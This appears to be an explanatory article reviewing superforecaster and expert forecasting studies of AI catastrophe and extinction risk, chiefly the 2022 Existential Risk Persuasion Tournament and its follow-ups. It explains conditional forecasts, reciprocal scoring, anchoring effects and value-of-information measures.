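# Forecasts by superforecasters and experts of how policies change AI risk

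## What these studies ask and how to read the answers

Governments considering a rule for AI developers, such as compulsory audits, a licence to train the largest models or a cap on computing power, need some idea of how much the rule would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to answer parts of this question by collecting probability estimates from forecasters with good track records, AI researchers, biologists and policy specialists. They have used tournaments, workshops and repeated surveys. Most of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, became known for running forecasting tournaments.

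These studies ask people for forecasts because no AI system has killed a large share of humanity. Researchers therefore can't calculate the risk from past frequencies, or compare how often such a disaster happened in countries with and without a licensing law. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one "with slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Forecasters may wait decades to learn whether a forecast was accurate, and it is hard to find near-term events that could stand in for the distant one.

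Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave another reason in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who argue about AI policy already rely on some probability of disaster but rarely state it. Written forecasts let readers see what probabilities people start from and where they disagree. Karger compared this with surveys that have recorded economists' inflation expectations since the 1960s. The comparison is a little generous, since inflation figures are published every month and economists can check their forecasts against them. Karger also conceded that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the numbers could be too high or too low.

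Wording alone can change the answers enormously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. Trained forecasters work with small probabilities more often and may be harder to sway. Even so, a difference this large is a good reason to be careful when comparing studies that word the same question differently.

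### Who answers

Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers select for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical and economic questions. The selection criteria vary somewhat between studies, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), seven of the eight superforecasters who rated questions held the official title that the company Good Judgment Inc. awards, and the eighth had a comparable record. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), researchers invited people who had done well in geopolitical tournaments. In a 2023 workshop, the online forecasting platform Metaculus used its own "Pro Forecasters", its nearest equivalent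 to superforecasters.

It is uncertain how well such a record predicts accuracy on this subject. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with the institute, notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical fields like AI, to distant dates, or to events unlike those they have forecast before, and forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100 involves all three. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring.

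A domain expert is a participant whom researchers choose for knowledge of a subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* likewise distinguishes "subject-matter expertise" from "proven forecasting track records". The subject varies by study. The 2025 biosecurity study recruited 46 experts from biosecurity and biology, while Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the think tank RAND. Expertise in a subject does not imply skill at forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes its respondents as having no known unusual forecasting ability, but as being among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

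Two of the studies also chose people partly for their opinions, so some of the gap between their experts and superforecasters comes from that selection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who already disagreed about AI worked together to find the source of their disagreement. Everyone on the concerned side was a domain expert, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues had a similar split and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their two groups differed because of their training, their forecasting ability or their prior beliefs about the level of risk.

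### Reading a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast is the probability a forecaster gives to an outcome on the assumption that some other event has happened. McCaslin and colleagues explain the idea with an infection. Suppose you are estimating the chance that someone has caught a disease. You learn that the person is vaccinated, and you halve your estimate. Then you learn that the person has been exposed, and you multiply the new estimate by 3.5. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

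For each policy, the forecaster estimates the chance of catastrophe if the policy is in force and the chance if it is not. The difference between the two estimates shows how much more or less likely the forecaster thinks catastrophe is when the policy is in force, which may differ from how much the policy itself would change the risk.

Metaculus asked forecasters when AI systems capable of developing AI software would arrive if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and when they would arrive if it did not. Twelve forecasters took part, and the forecast date was about fifteen months later with the restriction than without it. The restriction did not come, so Metaculus annulled the "if yes" branch, and nobody can check whether that forecast was right. Any such pair of forecasts loses one half, because the country either adopts the rule or doesn't.

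An invented example shows how to read the size of an effect. Three forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 3%, 4% and 10% without a licensing law, and at 3%, 1% and 8% with one. The median, which is the middle estimate when sorted, falls from 4% to 3%. That is a drop of one percentage point, or a quarter of the starting risk.

A fall from 0.4% to 0.3% also removes a quarter of the starting risk, but only a tenth of a percentage point. Two groups can therefore agree on the fraction of the risk a law would remove and still differ tenfold on the number of percentage points. If a catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths, lowering its probability by one percentage point avoids at least 8 million deaths in expectation, and lowering it by a tenth of a point avoids at least 800,000. A policymaker weighing a law's costs needs the reduction in percentage points, while the fraction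 is more useful for comparing how effective people with different estimates of the starting risk think the law would be.

Researchers often prefer the median because a single extreme answer has little effect on it. If the third forecaster had said 90% instead of 10% without the law, the median would still be 4%, but the mean would rise from about 5.7% to 32%. The 2022 tournament and the Metaculus workshop report medians. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports means, so a worried minority may raise its figures more than it would raise medians.

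When a study publishes only the two group medians, readers can't tell which forecasters changed their forecasts or by how much. In the example, one forecaster made no change, one lowered their forecast by two points and one by three. The median change was two points, twice the drop in the group median.

It also matters what the researchers subtract from what. An ordinary forecast, with no condition attached, already includes some chance that the law passes. Say the group puts that chance at 20%. Using the medians from the example, the unconditional risk should then be:

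0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.8%

Measured from that starting point, the law appears to remove 0.8 of a point instead of a full point. The 2025 biosecurity study used yet another starting point. Its researchers first asked people to assume that AI had given many non-experts the ability to make a dangerous virus, and then asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The study's effect sizes therefore measure reductions from a risk that the assumption had already raised.

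### What counts as a catastrophe

The 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population. Saeri and colleagues set a far lower threshold, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms and privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, used the 10% definition in one question and a threshold of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in another.

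Financial losses alone can meet two of these definitions. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues and a major harm event in the 2026 survey, but it would come nowhere near the tournament's definition. A loss of that size is imaginable, since losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025 alone, though no single event caused them.

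Saeri and colleagues warn that some experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that comparison with the forecasting tournaments is difficult because their definition is more lenient. An estimate of "the risk of an AI catastrophe" is hard to interpret without its threshold. The 2026 survey gives the best view of how much the threshold matters, since the same panel answered both questions. Its median expert thought the smaller event more likely than not by 2050 but gave the larger one a single-digit percentage chance.

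Other studies asked about different outcomes. The biosecurity researchers asked about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. McCaslin and colleagues asked about extinction, meaning a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. At the Metaculus workshop, a "moderate" catastrophe meant a disaster serious enough to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, with no minimum number of deaths.

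The studies also cover different time spans. Saeri and colleagues asked about the five years to late 2030, the tournament's questions extended to dates as late as 2100, and participants in the biosecurity study estimated the risk for 2028 alone. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to about 5% over five years and about 53% over 75, so a small annual figure can mean more danger than a larger figure for the whole century.

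### What each study has

The table shows the design of eight studies. Two are Delphi studies, in which experts answer, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. "Survey" in the last column refers to how researchers collected the answers.

| Study | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Policy condition | Catastrophe outcome | Discussion between participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: over 10% of humanity dead; extinction | Yes |
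| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No: other events | Yes: existential catastrophe | Yes |
| Conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly: compute restrictions | Yes: extinction | No: one-to-one interviews |
| Workshop, Metaculus, 2023 | Pro Forecasters | Yes | Yes | Partly: asked without a policy condition | Yes |
| Epidemic study, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Yes | Yes: biology and biosecurity | Yes: safeguards | Partly: epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Survey |
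| MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | Partly: unspecified mitigations | Yes: lower threshold | Anonymous, over three rounds |
| RAND Delphi study, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes: 11 categories of measure | No: desirability and feasibility | Online, over three rounds |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No: pace of AI progress | Yes: two thresholds | Survey |

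None of these studies has an entry in every column. The Metaculus workshop seems to come closest, with forecasters and experts in mixed teams and policies as specific as a limit on computing power. But its participants usually forecast a policy's effect on an intermediate outcome, such as whether AI systems would start to improve themselves. They gave a probability that a tenth of humanity would die, but not how a policy would change it. McCaslin and colleagues did connect a question about compute restrictions to human extinction, using ratings from eight superforecasters.

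The eight studies are also not fully independent of one another. Five come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and McCaslin and colleagues picked the three superforecasters they interviewed from the most engaged participants in the 2022 tournament. Similar answers in two studies may partly reflect the same people or the same way of asking questions.

A policymaker would want the empty cells filled with what McCaslin and colleagues call "risk mitigation forecasts", in which experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would reduce a risk most and what those policies would cost. In their plan for a forecasting project, these forecasts come after researchers have found the right questions and estimated the risk. Their own study was about finding the questions.

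## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to estimate the risk itself ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock and Karger had applied for a grant the summer before. COVID-19 had drawn attention to pandemics, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had published *The Precipice*, a book with his estimates of how likely various threats were to destroy humanity's future. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that many people cited Ord's numbers although they were one person's forecasts. He and Tetlock wanted a large group to answer the same questions under the same definitions. Writing the definitions took about six months, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

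### Who took part

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The full report lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological risk results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the same totals. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses them, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters, because 88 answered the question about extinction from AI.

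Analysts chose the experts from about 500 applicants, based on their publications and work history. Karger calls the result a "convenience sample". Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and in which many people worry about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The "AI experts" in the results are about thirty people from this sample.

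Selection may also have skewed the groups in other ways. Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have had no time for a four-month exercise. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and did not expect to enjoy forecasting them. If others declined for the same reasons, the superforecasters who joined were more worried than superforecasters in general.

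### From solo forecasts to mixed teams

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams, mixing experts from all the fields, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage they merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other's arguments. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. At every stage participants wrote down their reasons as well as their forecasts, and they produced more than five million words.

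All participants had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. For AI extinction, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world population below 5,000. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer more.

### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

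The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the shorter-run questions. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

For the distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave their own forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters would say and what the experts would say. Only those two predictions counted towards the score.

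In a hypothetical example, Ana thinks there is an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She predicts that the median superforecaster will say 3% and the median expert 10%. Ben thinks the chance is 30%, and he predicts medians of 15% and 35%. The actual medians are 2% and 12%. If the score is the sum of the errors, Ana is off by 1 + 2 = 3 points and Ben by 13 + 23 = 36, so Ana gets the bonus. Ben may still be right about AI, because the score doesn't take his 30% forecast into account.

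In their 2022 paper on existential risk forecasts, Karger and colleagues proposed that top forecasters should predict one another's answers. They proposed top forecasters because the method assumes that the people being predicted are themselves trying hard to reach the truth. If they are, predicting their answers is close to working out the right answer. Karger pointed out that the choice of group matters a great deal. Someone who has to predict how a random person in New York would answer a hard question may do best by saying 50%, whatever the evidence.

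He and his co-authors had tested reciprocal scoring on three groups of 500 members of the public. They paid the first group nothing for accuracy, the second for being close to the real outcome, and the third for being close to what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on questions that resolve soon. It can't show that the method works for extinction by 2100, because the superforecasters' answer to that question may be far from the truth.

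To encourage good arguments, the organisers also had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes further bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other people's forecasts accurately.

### The people who best predicted others were less worried

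In both groups, participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every risk. The difference was large among AI experts. Their median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% overall but 3% among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores, close to the superforecasters' figure of about 2%.

The superforecasters did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, but that may not mean their lower forecasts of risk are more likely to be right. They did better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may know their colleagues well without knowing more about AI.

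Forecasters who gave low probabilities may also score better at predicting other people's forecasts because of how errors are measured. Suppose people tend to assume that others agree with them. Someone who believes 30% and expects both groups to say 30% misses the medians of 2% and 12% by a total of 46 points, while someone who believes 0.01% and expects both groups to agree misses by about 14. Any score that counts misses in percentage points therefore penalises the more worried person more for the same mistake. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) did find that people strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. That makes them worse judges of other people's opinions and perhaps of AI too, though being wrong about opinions doesn't imply being wrong about AI.

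Short-run accuracy hasn't settled the matter either. When 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on them and their beliefs about long-run risk.

### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the final medians for 2100. For each named threat, the expert figure is the median of the specialists in that threat.

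| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups' forecasts of AI catastrophe differed by about ten percentage points, or a factor of nearly six. Their forecasts of extinction from AI differed by less than three points, but by a factor of about eight. Both groups thought AI was the most likely of the listed threats to cause human extinction. However, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of doing so, nearly twice their figure for AI.

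The forecasts depend as much on the date as on the group. The median superforecaster gave AI extinction a probability of 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, while the median AI expert gave it 0.02% and 1.1%. The experts' median was therefore 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, although the gap in percentage points grew. Superforecasters placed almost all of the century's risk after 2050.

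Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about how advanced AI would affect the world than about how capable it would become. The median expert thought an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, would arrive in 2046, and the median superforecaster said 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

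In the teams' written reasons, sceptics argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily difficult, since people live in deserts, on small islands and in isolated tribes that an AI would have little reason to hunt down. They pointed to failed predictions of human-level AI. They also expected people to regulate dangerous systems, or not to give them control of anything critical. The more worried participants thought an AI might design a pathogen, or that armies might build systems they did not understand into their nuclear planning. They expected companies and governments to hand control to AI because it would be much more efficient, and they doubted that regulation would keep up. These are partly disagreements about policy, and nobody can tell how much a superforecaster's forecast of 0.38% depends on expecting governments to do something useful.

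Karger drew some reassurance from the last row of the table. If experts simply exaggerated all small risks, they would have exaggerated the risk from asteroids too, and they didn't. This point is fair but limited, because scientists have published estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and no such estimate exists for AI. Two groups who look up the same estimate will agree however good or bad their judgement is.

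People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, possibly because some people are generally pessimistic and others optimistic. Karger offered two other explanations. The world may be fragile or resilient in a way that affects all these threats, or participants may expect AI to make the other dangers worse. He said the tournament's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

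### How far discussion moved them

In the first, private stage, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points because the experts lowered their forecasts. The experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

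Karger also reported some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk. He put little weight on any of the convergence, including that for 2100. The change for 2100 is statistically significant by the usual test, but the simple version of that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and the forecasters had been reading each other's arguments for months. News during the tournament might also have made the experts less worried, because AI safety was getting more attention. On the shorter-run questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for the researchers to measure convergence.

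Dropouts further weaken the comparison. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts left sooner, the expert median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger acknowledged that this was a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He was less concerned about the final medians, because the people who stayed changed little and he thought those who left would not have changed much either.

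Four months of argument, with money offered for persuasion, had little effect. Karger and colleagues think this was because people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when no embarrassing result would arrive in their lifetime. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. That would be expected if the prospect of being proved wrong keeps people moderate, but also if they sincerely thought the danger lay decades away. The researchers' explanation is therefore plausible, but this pattern isn't enough to establish it.

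Participants tended to blame the format. One superforecaster recalled that discussion had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organisers had asked people to divide their attention among many of the 59 questions, but he would have preferred to debate a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He also said that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as more hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

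Others described common frustrations of long online projects. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, waited more than a week for comments, and by then had forgotten their reasoning. Teams consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many notes were hasty. By the time experts and superforecasters met, people were tired and no longer had to post. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

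Karger accepted much of this. He said he would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates, perhaps by putting two people who disagree on a video call. But bad format was probably not the only reason participants still disagreed, because a later project with selected opponents and far more discussion per person also produced little agreement.

### Anchoring and the quality of the answers

Some critics think the forecasts reflect the questionnaire more than they reflect the risk from AI. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates: four of 5%, one of 10%, one of "0 to 10%" and one of 0.05%. The AI experts' median forecast fell from 6% at the start to 3% at the end. One critic asked whether it was a coincidence that they finished so close to 5%, the estimate that appeared four times in the material they had just read.

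The list can't explain the gap between the groups by itself, because the superforecasters could read it too and started at 0.5%. The critic replied that superforecasters are better at resisting such cues and may have noticed that most of the estimates came from the same effective altruist circles. Others argued that the experts came from much the same circles as the people who made the earlier estimates, so similar answers were to be expected. The earlier estimates may also have lowered some forecasts. A participant who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that many colleagues had treated Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and did not want to seem crazier than that.

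A parallel survey of the public gives more reason to worry about these forecasts. The median respondent at first gave AI extinction by 2100 a 2% chance, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. When the researchers then showed respondents the odds of several rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million, the almost millionfold difference mentioned earlier.

It isn't obvious which of these answers is better. Karger thinks most people have little intuition for the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, so examples could help them. But when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest remaining number. They apparently meant only "very unlikely," so neither of their numbers deserves much trust.

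Nobody had tried the same experiment on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave his interview in 2024. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity below the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, partly because most of the experts already held considered views. The critic replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one could change the experts' median by a factor of a thousand or more.

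Some participants also complained about the effort others made. One believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he had no such record, and he described a teammate who said humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few absurd answers have little effect on a median, but if superforecasters were selected loosely, their median is weaker evidence of what people with proven accuracy believe. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, said some were excellent and others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He added that critics can always say participants should have tried harder, and that this group had engaged more than those in any earlier study of the subject.

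### The spread behind the medians

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Half of the superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at or below 0.38%. Their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero, and a few entered exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates between about 0.1% and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones. For extinction by 2030, the experts' highest estimate was roughly ten billion times their lowest.

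Some of this spread matters little in practice. A government would treat a risk of one in a million much like a risk of one in a trillion, and probably no one can tell the two apart by thinking about them. The spread at the upper end matters more, because an expert who puts the risk at 1% would want very different laws from one who puts it at 50%. The report's figure of 3% summarizes a group that includes both.

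The confidence intervals around the medians show how precisely the tournament estimated the median opinion among people like its participants. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval is only about twice the lower end. This narrow range can mislead because it doesn't measure how much the superforecasters disagreed, how unsure each of them was, or how far the median might be from the truth.

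Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the two groups' forecasts. He suggested checking whether a decision comes out the same with 0.3% and with 3%, and being less confident in it if it doesn't. His example was a study by the economist Matt Clancy on whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, whose results depended heavily on which group's forecasts Clancy used. Decisions about many AI policies probably also depend on this choice, since halving the extinction risk would lower it by about eight times as many percentage points under the experts' median forecast as under the superforecasters'.

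### Spending, but no policies

Karger and colleagues mentioned the impact of "risk-mitigation options" in their 2022 paper, but the tournament's organisers did not ask how any law or safeguard would change the risk. Karger later wondered whether the two groups, despite disagreeing tenfold on risk, might agree on policies such as making AI developers legally liable for harm. The tournament has no data on whether they would.

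In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided three resources among the different risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on them. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of each, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk after the tournament. Apparently even people who put the probability of extinction from AI well below 1% thought the problem deserved more money than it was getting. Nobody asked participants how much the money would reduce the risks, so their answers show their priorities but not how much they expected the spending to help.

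The final survey also included a few forecasts conditional on the arrival of powerful AI. Superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070, they gave 1%. AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The assumption seems to have raised the superforecasters' forecast more than fourfold and the experts' threefold.

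But the two questions were worded differently. The first was about extinction caused by AI, and the second was about human extinction, with no cause mentioned. In the main tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, exactly the same as their medians here assuming general AI. The match may be partly luck, since somewhat different sets of people answered. Still, the change in wording could explain most or all of the apparent increase, so it would be unwise to use that increase to estimate how much danger general AI would add, or how much a policy that delayed it would prevent.

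## Two follow-up studies on what would change forecasters' minds

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely when the tournament ended, and some readers suspected that the two sides had not argued enough or had not understood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a much smaller group. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would change their minds.

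In a separate project between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed experts about which future events would make them more or less worried about AI. Both teams asked about a few laws and treaties, and the first team also published estimates of the risk with and without them.

### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven "sceptics" had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them. Several of the concerned participants also had strong public track records on short-run forecasts.

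All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study defines this as extinction, or a collapse that begins before 2100 and, for at least a million years, keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million. This is a much stricter threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. If AI killed seven billion people and the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, the disaster would not count.

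The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's view. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

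| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell.

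The forecasters' changes of mind may have had little to do with their opponents' arguments. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts cited responses like these from governments and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and deciding that at least the EU and the United States would probably adopt rules that reduced the risk. These are only a few people, but their forecasts clearly depended on what they expected governments to do.

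### Why the two sides still disagreed

In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists mostly matched, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason why the two groups disagreed. The concerned group knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that theories without real examples deserved little weight. The sceptics knew that the concerned group worried about fast progress, commercial pressure and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend).

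A reader commenting below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, when describing the concerned side's views, left out that side's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The omission is important because this argument mirrors the sceptics' own argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong. However, the full report quotes only one concerned participant making the argument about survival.

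The strict definition of catastrophe explains part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with nearly 170-fold for existential catastrophe.

Time horizon made a larger difference. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the two groups expected the danger at very different times. (The medians for separate periods do not add up to the median for the whole.)

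| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed because of its cost, an agreement to hold it back, or some other reason. Some of the sceptics' optimism about this century may therefore come from expecting people to be cautious.

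The agreement over the thousand years to 3023 is interesting but fragile, because it concerns a much milder set of outcomes than extinction and nobody has a track record of accurate forecasts that far ahead.

The groups also started from different precedents. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader of the institute's summary thought the burden of proof could explain that willingness. Nobody has ever built an AI smarter than humans or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to the historical record. Someone who expects a break with that record has to explain how it would happen, which usually takes several steps.

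A third reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned side. The reader said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. That failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers recruited these sceptics for still giving forecasts below 1% after the tournament, where they had already met many of the same arguments. Any superforecaster persuaded by those arguments during the tournament would not have qualified as a sceptic.

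Neither side put much trust in the other's authorities. The researchers asked participants to imagine that by 2030 at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. The median concerned participant would then put the risk at 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. One sceptic said that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The question that mattered most to the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would rise to at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, though group loyalty is also possible.

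### How to measure the value of an answer

The project's main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would greatly change a forecaster's view of the main question. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

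For every question, the forecasters estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's answers implied about the risk if the event did not happen.

They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to move their forecast on another. The formula is:

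value of information = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

Here c is the probability of the event and p is the current forecast of catastrophe. The forecast becomes p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it does not. D measures how far a new forecast q is from the old forecast p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated with base-10 logarithms. It gives more weight to a change from 0.1% to 0.2% than subtracting the percentages would, which suits a study in which many forecasts are close to zero.

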